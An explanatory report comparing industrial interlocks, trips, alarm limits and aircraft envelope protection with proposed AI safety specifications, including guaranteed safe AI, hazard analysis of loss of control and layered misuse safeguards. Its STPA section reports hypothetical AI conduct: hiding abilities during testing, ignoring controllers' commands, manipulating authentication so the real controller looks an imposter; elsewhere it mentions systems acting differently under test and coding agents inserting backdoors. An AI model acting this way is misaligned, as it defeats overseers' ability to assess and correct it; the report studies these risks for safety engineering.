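# Interlocks, safe operating limits and envelope protection as models for AI safety properties

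## What interlocks, operating limits and AI safety specifications are

An interlock is a device or rule that prevents a control action unless stated conditions hold. For example, a microwave oven will not generate microwaves while its door is open, whatever settings the user has chosen, because switches behind the latch cut the power. Engineers have put such hard bounds on automated machinery in chemical plants, aircraft and power grids for decades, and some AI researchers now want to write comparable bounds for AI systems.

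*Microwave ovens*, a US regulation in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), defines a safety interlock as a device or system of devices "intended to prevent generation of microwave energy when access to the cavity is possible". Every oven must have at least two working interlocks, at least one of which must be out of reach of any part of the human body and of any object with a straight insertable length of 10 centimetres. The failure of a single component must not disable them all. If a required interlock fails, a monitor must disable the oven until someone repairs it. Microwave leakage 5 centimetres from the surface may not exceed 1 milliwatt per square centimetre before sale and 5 milliwatts afterwards.

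The clause about single components guards against something that has happened. The US Food and Drug Administration, which explains the standard on its *Microwave Ovens* page, has also published a notice about an oven in which a bare connector came loose, touched the next terminal and welded itself to it. That one fault bypassed every interlock, so the oven would run with its door open. According to the notice, the manufacturer then examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the regulators concluded that the incident was isolated.

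### Interlocks, trips and limits

*Control systems*, guidance for major-hazard sites from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes interlocks from trips. An interlock stops an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard. A trip acts automatically after a measured variable has passed a set value, in time to return the system to a safe state.

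In an invented example, two chemicals react in a stirred reactor and give off heat. An interlock keeps the feed valve shut unless the stirrer is turning. It acts when nothing has gone wrong, and only removes an option. A trip closes the feed valve and fully opens the cooling water when the temperature passes 110 °C. By then something has gone wrong, and the trip must take effect before the reaction gets out of control.

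Interlocks and trips also reset differently. The interlock releases the valve by itself once the stirrer turns, and HSE describes interlocks as self-resetting by nature. A trip should stay tripped unless letting it reset is adequately justified, presumably because someone should find out why the reactor overheated before it runs again.

The microwave oven is a borderline case between an interlock and a trip. According to the FDA page, its interlocks stop the microwaves the moment the user releases the latch, so they can act during operation as well as before it. They still count as interlocks because they check the door, which must be closed for heating to be allowed. A trip would instead use a radiation meter on the outside of the oven and switch the oven off when the reading rose too high, after the cook had already received some of the radiation.

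This difference matters a good deal for AI systems. A designer can write an interlock only if she can name the dangerous action beforehand. A trip requires less foresight because the danger only has to show up in some measurement, but it must show up early enough for the trip's response to work.

A safe operating limit is the value of a process variable beyond which nobody may run the plant, set with a margin before the equipment fails. If the invented reactor's lining starts to fail at 150 °C, its engineers might set the safe operating limit at 120 °C and the trip at 110 °C to leave room for overshoot. The normal operating range lies below all of these, and the ordinary control system keeps the temperature within it. Margetts (1987), writing on batch processes, described the same layering, in which alarms prompt the operator at predetermined limits and the reaction must stop if it exceeds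 the safe limits.

Envelope protection consists of flight-control functions that keep an aircraft within limits such as angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and load factor (lift as a multiple of weight). On an Airbus airliner in its normal flight-control mode, a pilot who pulls the sidestick all the way back gets the largest angle of attack that the computers allow, and the wing does not stall. The computers keep flying the aircraft and remove only the dangerous part of the pilot's command, without shutting anything down.

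A grid operating limit is the most power that the operators of an electricity network allow to flow over a line or group of lines, chosen so that the network survives the sudden loss of one of them. Suppose that two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts. The operators cap the combined flow at 1,000 megawatts even when both lines are working, because if lightning takes out one line, the other must immediately carry everything.

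### The parts they share

All these bounds have the same five parts: a system under control, a measured variable, a threshold, an actuator that can override the normal controller, and a safe state in which the hazard cannot develop. The table has no separate row for the safe operating limit because engineers derive the trip's threshold from it.

| Bound | Controlled system | Measured variable | Threshold | Actuator | Safe state |
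|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Microwave oven | Door position | Fully closed | Switches in the power supply | No microwaves |
| Trip | Reactor | Temperature | 110 °C | Feed and cooling valves | Feed shut, contents cooling |
| Envelope protection | Airliner | Angle of attack | A set angle short of the stall | Control surfaces on wings and tail | Flight at or below that angle |
| Grid operating limit | Two parallel lines | Combined flow | 1,000 megawatts | Output of power stations | A flow that one line can carry alone |

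IEC 61511-1, an international standard for the process industries, names the parts of the hardware. A sensor measures the condition of the process, a logic solver determines the response, and a final element, such as a valve, carries out the physical action. The standard also defines four integrity levels for how reliable this chain must be. India adopted the 2003 text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009).

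The safe state is harder to define than the table suggests. The standard's definition, the "state of the process when safety is achieved", is close to circular. A note adds that some processes have to pass through several intermediate safe states, and that in some situations a safe state exists only under continuous control, as it does for an airliner throughout its flight. A batch reactor's safe state changes with the stage of the process. Margetts explained that a shutdown during filling or emptying means abandoning the sequence and setting the valves to their safe positions, whereas a reaction under way has to be stopped. HSE makes a related distinction between passive actions, such as cutting the power, and active ones, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction. Active protection depends on supplies of power, air or coolant, and one fault in a supply can disable several safeguards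 together.

The protective system's power to override the normal controller matters because engineers do not rely on that controller to be safe. HSE notes that companies install process control systems mainly for economic reasons, and asks assessors to treat a control system failure as one way a hazard can begin. The protective system must be sufficiently independent of the control system. A trip signal should normally go straight to the final switch, without passing through programmable motor controls whose failures are hard to predict. An engineer can then limit what a controller does without understanding everything about it, which is the main reason the approach appeals to people who work on AI.

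In the same guidance, HSE classes any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and asks for a specific assessment of its risks. The document is undated and its references stop in the 1990s, so it can't be taken as a judgment of present systems, but it does show that the practice developed around controllers with a fixed design and a small, known set of outputs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

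Guaranteed safe AI is the proposal that comes closest to applying this practice to AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives this name to a family of approaches that equip an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, and defines them by three components.

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change the world around it. For the reactor it would be the equations for the heat that the reaction produces and the cooling removes. It need not cover everything, only what the safety question depends on.
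- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, for instance that the temperature never exceeds 120 °C.
- The verifier checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit. At best this is a formal proof; it may also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

The method can be used regardless of how the AI system was made or whether anyone can interpret it, provided the verifier can establish that the system's outputs meet the specification. In both this proposal and a reactor trip, the assurance comes from outside the controller.

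Safety limits for ovens and for advanced AI differ in how far testing can verify them. Inspectors check a microwave oven by running it at full power with about 275 millilitres of tap water inside and measuring the leakage. This is enough for an oven because it will behave in a kitchen as it did in the laboratory. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give the same confidence in advanced AI, because the inputs shift after release and a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They therefore insist on a model and a proof.

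The guarantee from a proof of this sort depends on the accuracy of its world model, and the paper gives a formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe relative to the model over n steps, then the system meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, even though the proof is valid in both cases.

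The industrial comparison is weakest for specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues note that writing safety specifications is routine in automated controller design, as in collision avoidance for robots, controllers that keep a drone inside a safe region, and medical device software. It gets harder as AI systems work in more general and open-ended settings. The paper's example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the person and the world that the world model would have to be enormously detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. "Harmful" also has unclear boundaries. A measurable proxy for it may match human judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching once a capable system optimises against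 it.

The paper ranks specifications from 0, where there is none, to 7, where the specification encodes everything that people might want in all contexts. Level 3 covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to state formally. The oven door and the reactor limit fit this level well. So do several of the paper's near-term projects that are effectively interlocks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or a computer that provably blocks logins without the right credentials.

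Optimists about the transfer can argue that level 3 goes further than it seems. Engineers can state what safety means for a whole self-driving car without being able to define correct recognition of a pedestrian, just as they can set a reactor's temperature limit without specifying how to run the reaction well. But a car and a reactor can do harm in a limited number of ways, which engineers have had a long time to list, and nobody has such a list for a general AI system. Whether a manageable number of narrow bounds can cover enough of what such a system might do seems to be an open question. The answer may well differ between an AI agent with access to one database and an AI agent with access to the internet.

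The idea has already run into practical trouble. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme around it, and in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) promised engineering safety measures for AI like those that society expects of critical infrastructure. On an earlier page, ARIA had made the comparison with nuclear power and passenger aviation. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still described a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller, as in industrial systems. But she thought a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" was less likely than before. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, while the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. There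 will therefore probably be less evidence from plants and grids than the original plan implied.

The question is which features of the engineering specifications could serve as properties for more general AI systems. A property here is a statement about a system that someone can write down in advance, check, and enforce even when the system would choose otherwise.

An engineer specifies a bound in roughly this order. She chooses a variable to limit, sets the operating, alarm and trip values, and specifies what the protective function must do and how reliably. She decides whether the limit should be fixed, depend on the current state or depend on predicted states. She may also write it as a set of states that the system must never leave, for which control theorists use control barrier functions. She then checks the measurement, the side effects on the wider system, and whether a system that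 searches for gaps can get round the limit. This report follows the same order, then covers the limits that developers have built for AI so far, a worked example of an agent that manages a database, and what carries over to AI.

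## Choosing a variable that can be bounded

To set a limit, an engineer starts with the harm she wants to prevent and works back to a quantity she can measure. Someone had to derive the reactor's 120 °C limit from the goal that nobody should be hurt, even though the limit looks obvious once written down. Engineers call this work hazard analysis, and several researchers have recently tried one of its methods on AI systems.

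### From a hazard to a constraint

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for listing the ways a controller can put a system into a dangerous state by giving a command or failing to give one. It rests on the systems engineer Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents come from inadequate control over a whole system and can happen without any part breaking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps, which the invented reactor can illustrate.

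1. The analyst names the losses she wants to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. Here the loss is injury to workers, and the hazard is a reaction that produces heat faster than the cooling removes it.
2. She draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back. The control system commands the feed and cooling valves, a thermometer reports the temperature, and an operator supervises.
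3. She asks how each command could be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Failing to open the cooling valve is the plain case. Opening it fully at the start of the batch is also unsafe, because cold reactants may build up without reacting and then release all their heat together.
4. She works out why the controller might do any of this. For example, residue on the thermometer might make it read low.

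The constraint restates the hazard as a state the system must not enter. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes this step and adds "if-then" constraints for what the system must do if it enters that state anyway. For the reactor, heat production must not exceed cooling, and if it does, the feed valve must close. Neither constraint includes a number, so the engineer still needs a variable that shows when the hazard is developing. Temperature works because it rises whenever the reaction produces more heat than the cooling removes.

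### STPA applied to AI

The case for using STPA on AI is that a deployed model is one part of a larger system. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) lists input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident response among the processes around a frontier model, and argues that their interactions could produce behaviour that analysing each process alone would not reveal. According to Barrett and colleagues, Mylius applied the method to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors (hidden ways into a system), and found that it can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

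Barrett and colleagues had a more general aim. They wanted a common way to describe how people might lose control of an AI system, and a set of prompts for whoever is responsible for one. They took a very simple arrangement, in which human controllers oversee a process containing an AI during normal operation, and asked how the characteristics of AI could make each part of it fail. The resulting table covers some familiar worries and some less familiar ones:

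- The controllers may see that they need to switch the AI off and still not do it, because revenue or an essential service depends on it.
- They may underestimate the AI because it hid its abilities in testing, and so run it under safeguards designed for a weaker system.
- The AI may ignore a command because the command conflicts with its goals, or because it judges, perhaps correctly, that obeying would cause a hazard.
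- It may manipulate the authentication mechanism so that the real controller appears to be an imposter.

They expect it to be especially hard to prevent commands that come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time, because an AI may act much faster than the people controlling it.

The team then tried the table on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to apply and many of its rows relevant. This is weak evidence, since they tested their own table on a case they had made up. They also say they did not compare it with frameworks built on other methods.

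The paper's analysis does not cover groups of AI agents, AI systems that improve themselves or change their own training, systems without a single controller, or controllers that combine people and AI. It also excludes malicious people, the managers and regulators above the controllers, and every phase of an AI system's life except operation. The paper treats misalignment as a cause of lost control but does not try to solve it, and it does not address whether anyone should build more capable systems. According to the paper, whether the framework applies to AI at or beyond human level is an open question, with no evidence either way.

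A smaller gap matters more to anyone writing a limit. In the paper's example row, the entry under "Hazard" reads "System safety constraint X not met", and the user has to supply X. The table explains well how a kill switch might fail, but someone still has to decide which measurement should make a person press it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* does fill in some constraints, and one of them requires safeguards and oversight to be "calibrated to match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model. That is a sensible goal, but it comes with no unit or instrument for measuring it, so two inspectors could look at the same system and disagree about whether it holds.

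### What makes a variable boundable

Temperature is a good variable to limit in the reactor for four reasons. It is a single number. A thermometer measures it within seconds, while the contents might take many minutes to heat from 110 °C to the point where the lining fails. Known physics connects it to the harm. And engineers can find the failure threshold by heating samples of the lining until they fail.

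The number of variables matters because it affects how many tests are needed. If failure depended on ten interacting quantities, and the engineers wanted to test every combination of ten values of each, they would need ten billion tests.

The airspeed of an aircraft seems to do just as well, and a pilot who has been told to avoid stalling might reasonably want a minimum speed. The trouble lies in the threshold. The lift on a wing is

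L = ½ ρ V² S C

where ρ is the density of the air, V the speed, S the wing area and C the lift coefficient, which depends mainly on the angle of attack. As the angle increases, C rises to a maximum and then falls as the air stops following the upper surface. That is the stall. For a given configuration, meaning a given setting of the flaps and similar surfaces, it happens near a fixed angle, say 15 degrees, whatever the aircraft weighs.

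In a manoeuvre, the wing must produce lift equal to the load factor n times the weight W. Setting C to its maximum and solving for the speed gives the stall speed:

V = √(2nW / (ρ S C_max))

The stall speed therefore rises with the square root of the load factor. In a level turn at bank angle φ, only the vertical part of the lift holds the aircraft up, so the load factor n is 1/cos φ. At 60 degrees n is 2, and a wing that stalls at 120 knots in level flight stalls at 120 × √2, or about 170 knots. Suppose the designer has set a minimum airspeed of 130 knots.

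| Bank angle in a level turn | Load factor | Stall speed (knots) | Floor minus stall speed (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 120 | +10 |
| 30° | 1.15 | 129 | +1 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 143 | −13 |
| 60° | 2.00 | 170 | −40 |

A pilot flying at exactly the 130-knot minimum will stall in a level turn if the bank exceeds about 32 degrees. Extra weight can also cause a stall above the minimum. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots with its wings level when it weighs 60 tonnes will stall at 134 knots when it weighs 75 tonnes. Raising the minimum to 170 knots would prevent the stall in the steep turn, but it would also forbid a straight approach at 150 knots, which is safe.

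A limit on angle of attack holds in every row of the table, which is why the Airbus protection described earlier acts on that angle. The stalling angle doesn't depend on weight or load factor, which change throughout a flight. It does depend on the flap setting and on ice on the wing, so the limit has to allow for these. A good variable is therefore one whose failure threshold barely changes across the situations in which the limit will apply.

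Some quantities that people propose to limit in AI behave more like airspeed. The amount of computation used to train a model is a single number that the developer knows before release. But the amount needed to reach a given ability falls as training methods improve, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models every year. Barrett and colleagues' list of ways to lose control includes constraints that stay fixed while capabilities advance.

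AI developers also set thresholds on the capabilities themselves. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, the safety engineers McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) looked at early versions of these frameworks. Google DeepMind's set critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, at which a model may pose heightened risk without further mitigation. McDermid and colleagues point out that, in safety engineering, these capability levels are neither hazards nor failure modes. A model that can acquire resources to run copies of itself might use them to make pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. Safety engineers judge a hazard in its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, while in a factory the most important control for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance starts.

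This seems right, but capability thresholds can still be useful. They work like an interlock, blocking a model's public release unless its test results meet stated conditions. As with any interlock, someone must know beforehand what to check, and a model that hides its abilities in testing would defeat the interlock.

### Controls outside and inside the AI system

Whether anyone can measure a harm in time also determines whether the control has to be extrinsic or intrinsic to the AI system. An extrinsic control uses a measurement from outside the AI. If an AI flies a drone, a separate device can monitor how close the wing is to stalling and take over when the margin gets too small, regardless of how the AI chose its path.

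An intrinsic control works on the AI's own decisions, and it becomes necessary when harm appears too late for an outside measurement to help. For example, an AI might recommend doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure to treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure responds quickly, but organ damage may take hours or days to appear, and sepsis causes the same damage by itself. An alarm triggered by organ damage would sound only after the doses had caused harm.

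The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a York project on this problem, which uses human experts' knowledge to define safety rules for the AI. Such rules can bound the decision when nobody can bound the outcome in time. Some limits can still be set outside the AI. For example, a syringe pump can enforce a maximum rate to prevent a gross overdose. But the pump cannot prevent a dose that is within the permitted range and wrong for the patient, so avoiding that error depends on the AI making good decisions.

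Many of the mistakes a general AI system could make resemble the sepsis case. If the coding agent in Mylius's scenario inserts a backdoor, no instrument shows anything unusual until an attacker uses it, perhaps months later. The same is true of bad advice that someone acts on next year. Intrinsic controls may be the only kind available here, but they lack the main advantage of interlocks and trips, which is that the engineer doesn't have to understand or trust the controller.

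### The argument for chokepoints

Another response is to look for a narrow step that a harmful plan has to pass through, instead of trying to measure the harm. If a machine at that step can check a few variables, it can block the plan without judging the planner's intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues call such tasks low-hanging fruit. Besides the DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, their examples include AI hardware that works only in permitted places, stops working after a set time, or has a remote throttle or kill switch. They also describe sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

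The DNA synthesiser does well on the four criteria. The machine must have the full DNA sequence, a string written in a four-letter alphabet, before it starts, so there is time to check it. The weak point is the link to harm, where much depends on how the engineer words the limit. A ban on sequences that closely match a list of known pathogens needs only a comparison of strings. Dalrymple and colleagues also sketch a more ambitious system, which would verify for any sequence that its risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. This system would need a model of how molecular structure causes disease.

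Critics of formal verification have mostly objected to its ambitious version. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over years. He notes that a leading simulation in 2022 covered one deliberately simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, while a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that proving synthesised DNA safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He also objected more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality, and said he would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

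A commenter on Dickson's post replied that the proposal was to check narrower questions than the ones Dickson attacked, and pointed to the list of pathogens. Agustin Martinez Suñé objected to Dickson's claim that advocates promise failure rates of zero, because the approach relies on a quantifiable bound and the specification may itself contain probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered Hatfield-Dodds's general objection by arguing that every safety strategy makes assumptions about the world and that a world model just makes them explicit.

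The replies succeed for the narrow version, and one of Dickson's own examples supports it. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would not fail through its own bugs. Dickson stresses that this guaranteed nothing about the landing, and by one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. But a check on DNA orders is itself software, so a proof that it never passes a listed sequence would be the same sort of proof. For an unlisted sequence, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds seem to be right, and nobody has answered them with a working model.

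Geofencing has the opposite weakness, because location is easy to measure but no physical law connects it to harm. A government chooses the boundary, and a chip inside it can run a dangerous model as well as one outside it. Geofencing limits who holds the hardware but has little effect on what they do with it.

A time limit is more useful because it shortens the period that the verifier has to cover. In the earlier example of a thousand steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, cutting the run to a hundred steps raises the guarantee from about 37 per cent to about 90 per cent. But approving ten such runs in a row brings it back to about 37 per cent, unless each renewal includes a new check of whether the model still fits the world.

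Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that designers should expect and plan for errors by AI agents, as safety engineers do for people, and should concentrate on the interface between agent and system. If an agent can act only through a digital chokepoint, such as a small formal language, the engineer has few variables to check. But a command may not do what its name suggests. In one of their examples, a command labelled "deliver pizza" fires a cannon. The engineer must therefore bound what each command does, whatever its name.

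Bellay and colleagues also warn that harmless steps can add up to a harmful one, as when several innocuous tasks together make up a cyber-attack. The DNA synthesiser has the same problem, because a buyer could order a dangerous genome in short pieces from several companies without any single order matching the list. The variable that matters is then the combination of all the orders, which no single machine can measure.

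### Harms with no agreed variable

Some harms do not seem to pass through any narrow step, and manipulation is probably the hardest of them. Dickson discusses a related case in which someone uses a chatbot's answers to mislead others. The developer can't know whether an answer will end up in a political speech or an email to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind the world model should describe. A true statement or a real photograph can also mislead when someone presents it out of context.

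One might use a survey to measure how far people's opinions move after a conversation with the system. But a good argument moves opinions too, so the measurement does not separate manipulation from persuasion that most people would welcome. Opinion change also has no clear limit like the point at which the reactor's lining fails, and engineers cannot find one by testing until people agree on what counts as failure. A system could also game any convenient substitute measure by optimising against it.

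Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as suited to systems that may no longer be safe to talk to directly, because they might model and exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would model human psychology soundly enough for that, or write a specification against exploiting it. The commenter also asked what share of economically valuable work would remain if the answer was to use such systems only for tasks that people can formally verify.

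Dalrymple and colleagues offer a partial answer: model a person as a set of possible behaviours and require the specification to hold for all of them. This could work for a road-crossing robot, which only needs to allow for every way a pedestrian might move. It works less well for manipulation. If the set includes everything a person might be talked into, almost no conversation will pass the check, and if the set is smaller, a manipulative system could push the person outside it. A developer could still restrict the system to outputs that a verifier can check, such as a mathematical proof or a design for a part. This would give the developer a variable that can be bounded, but it would rule out most current uses of chatbots.

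## Placing the operating, alarm and trip limits

Once an engineer has a variable she can bound, she normally sets several limits on it at rising values, so that a small deviation prompts a person to check the plant and only a large one shuts it down.

In a second invented reactor, the danger is pressure. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water removes, so the pressure rises if the water stops.

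| Pressure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | Normal operation | The control system adjusts the cooling to hold this pressure |
| 7 bar | Alarm | An operator finds the fault and corrects it |
| 8 bar | Trip | Automatic equipment stops the reaction without waiting for anyone |
| 10 bar | Relief valve and design pressure | The pressure overcomes a spring, and the valve vents the gas |

The safe operating limit here is the design pressure, the highest pressure the designers built the vessel for. The vessel would not burst at 10 bar, because the designers left a margin above that pressure, but nobody may run it there.

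The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to record the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure and flow, the consequences of leaving those limits, and how operators should correct or avoid deviations. Under ISA-18.2, the alarm standard of the International Society of Automation, a signal is an alarm only if it calls for a timely response from the operator. In this reactor, the operator responds to the 7 bar alarm by starting the standby cooling pump. A light with no instruction attached would not qualify. Under guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, an engineer may count the alarm as a protection layer only if it is also effective, independent of the other layers and open to audit.

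### Setting the gaps

If the cooling fails, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar a minute. It reaches the alarm limit after 10 minutes and the trip limit after 20. Above 8 bar the hot contents react much faster and the pressure climbs by 1 bar a minute, so it reaches the relief valve's setting 2 minutes later. The engineer puts the trip at 8 bar because a trip at 9 bar would give the automatic equipment 1 minute to work instead of 2.

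Measurement error can shorten the 10 minutes the operator has between the alarm and the trip. Suppose the alarm and the trip use separate gauges, each accurate to within 0.2 bar. If the alarm gauge reads 0.2 bar low, the alarm sounds when the true pressure is 7.2 bar. If the trip gauge reads 0.2 bar high, the trip acts at a true pressure of 7.8 bar. The pressure rises the 0.6 bar between them in 6 minutes, which is all the time the operator has.

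The operator might need a minute to notice the alarm, two to work out the cause and one to start the pump, and the water might need another two to take effect. That comes to 6 minutes. In general, if the pressure rises at a rate r, the operator needs a time t, and the two gauges may be wrong by e₁ and e₂, then

smallest safe gap = r × t + e₁ + e₂

For the reactor this is 0.1 × 6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 bar. An alarm at 7 bar therefore works, but leaves no extra margin.

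The engineer could lower the alarm to give the operator more time, but it has to stay above the range of normal readings. If the pressure varies by 0.3 bar in normal running, a gauge with an error of 0.2 bar will sometimes show 6.5 bar when nothing is wrong. An alarm at that value would sound so often that operators would probably learn to ignore it. If the pressure rose twice as fast after a cooling failure, the gap would have to be 1.6 bar, which puts the alarm at 6.4 bar, inside the range of normal readings. No alarm setting would then work, so the engineer would have to slow the process down or stop relying on the operator.

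### Independence between layers

Using one gauge for both the alarm and the trip would remove part of this problem, since both would be wrong by the same amount and the operator would have at least 8 minutes instead of 6. Engineers still prefer two gauges, because a single gauge stuck at 6 bar would disable both the alarm and the trip. If an alarm fails one time in ten and a trip one time in a hundred, both fail one time in a thousand only if the failures are independent.

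IEC 61511-1, the process-industry standard, requires the designer to assess whether common-cause failures between protection layers are unlikely enough, considering the layers' independence, diversity and physical separation. Diverse layers work on different principles, and the standard's introduction lists chemical, mechanical, hydraulic, pneumatic and electronic protection among the options. The relief valve adds diversity because it needs no electricity, so a power cut that stopped the trip would not stop the valve. But a sticky product could block both the pipe to the pressure gauge and the valve's inlet, and an engineer would find that only by looking for causes that affect both layers.

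A post on Instrumentation Tools, a forum for instrument engineers, recommends redundant parts to protect against random hardware faults, for example three sensors of which any two can trigger the trip. Using different kinds of sensor does not help against random faults, but it does help against a fault that identical sensors would share, such as a design error.

### The Buncefield overflow

Three alarms on one gauge failed together at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, on 11 December 2005. HSE and the Environment Agency, as the Competent Authority, published the official explanation, *Buncefield*, after the criminal proceedings ended in 2010.

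Petrol had been flowing since the previous evening into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. An automatic gauge displayed the level in the control room and had three alarms set at successively higher levels. A separate switch above those levels would close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound a final alarm if the petrol reached it.

At 3.05 a.m. the gauge stuck, and the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. All three alarms depended on that gauge, so none sounded, and the supervisors, who relied on the alarms, did not notice. The separate switch failed too. By 5.37 petrol was pouring out of vents in the roof. It formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across, which exploded at about 6.01, when someone pressed the fire alarm button and started the firewater pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40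 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch failed because of its test lever. With the lever horizontal, the switch worked normally. Raising the lever simulated a full tank. Lowering it was useful only in tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 lowering it disabled the switch. The manufacturer intended a padlock to hold the lever horizontal but did not explain this to the installers, who apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off.

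The gauge and the switch had no sensor in common, but their failure on the same night was less unlikely than that suggests. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and a switch with its lever down fails every time. The tank was therefore bound to overflow whenever the gauge stuck during a large delivery and nobody noticed.

The two devices were also linked through the people who maintained and managed them, which a common-cause review of only sensors and wiring would have missed. One contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, had installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge themselves and did not always record doing so, and managers had no reliable log of faults in either device. The Competent Authority pointed out that the unreliable gauge made the depot depend more on the switch, while the switch, which staff frequently left inoperable,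 made it depend more on the gauge.

Comparing the gauge's reading with the flow of petrol into the tank could have exposed the stuck gauge, because the level should have been rising. According to the Competent Authority, later versions of the gauging system could raise an alarm on such a mismatch. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, describes a similar function already installed at Buncefield, which compared a tank's intended level movement with its actual movement. Apparently nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912.

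The supervisors also did not know the filling rate, so they could not work out how much time they had. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A gap between two levels that took 10 minutes to fill at the lower flow would take about 6 at the higher.

The Competent Authority repeated a lesson from the inquiry into the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion that protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) began with a systematic assessment of how reliable each site's protection had to be, then covered high-integrity systems for keeping fuel in the tank.

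### Who may move or bypass a limit

At Buncefield, everyone in the control room could change the alarm settings, although the Competent Authority found no sign that this contributed to the accident. The eight supervisors each used the alarms in their own way. They sometimes let the tank level pass the second alarm and occasionally, when storage was short, the third. There was no written procedure for when this was acceptable.

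In a well-run plant, permission to change a limit gets harder to obtain as the limit gets more serious. In the invented reactor, an operator might be free to set a personal reminder at 6.7 bar. Moving the 7-bar alarm would need a process engineer's agreement, and moving the 8-bar trip would need a formal review. Nobody could raise the 10-bar limit without showing that the vessel could withstand the higher pressure.

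The US rule requires such a review for any change to equipment or procedures other than a like-for-like replacement. The review must cover the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Suppose a manager wants to raise the trip to 8.5 bar because it keeps stopping production. The review would show that, with pressure rising at 1 bar a minute, the operator gains only 30 seconds, while the automatic equipment loses 30 of its 120 seconds.

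Buncefield's safety report required a review of this kind whenever someone replaced critical equipment, but nobody carried one out when the new switch was fitted to Tank 912 in July 2004. A proper review would have asked how staff should test the new model, and answering that would have brought up the padlock.

Maintenance staff sometimes have to bypass a limit, for instance to test a trip without shutting the plant. A safe bypass has a named person who authorises it, an expiry time, a substitute safeguard and a visible sign in the control room that it is on. The lever at Buncefield was a bypass with none of these. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever dropping below the horizontal. This is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember it. The depot also used Tank 912 for almost three months in 2004 after people knew that the old switch did not work, and another busy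 petrol tank had no such switch for at least nine months.

### Layers around an AI model

AI developers also layer their safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described four layers it planned against misuse: access controls, classifiers that check inputs and outputs in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). For the monitoring, it suggested that a simple model such as Claude 3 Haiku could scan content and pass anything suspicious to the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Claude models would be checking each other's conversations.

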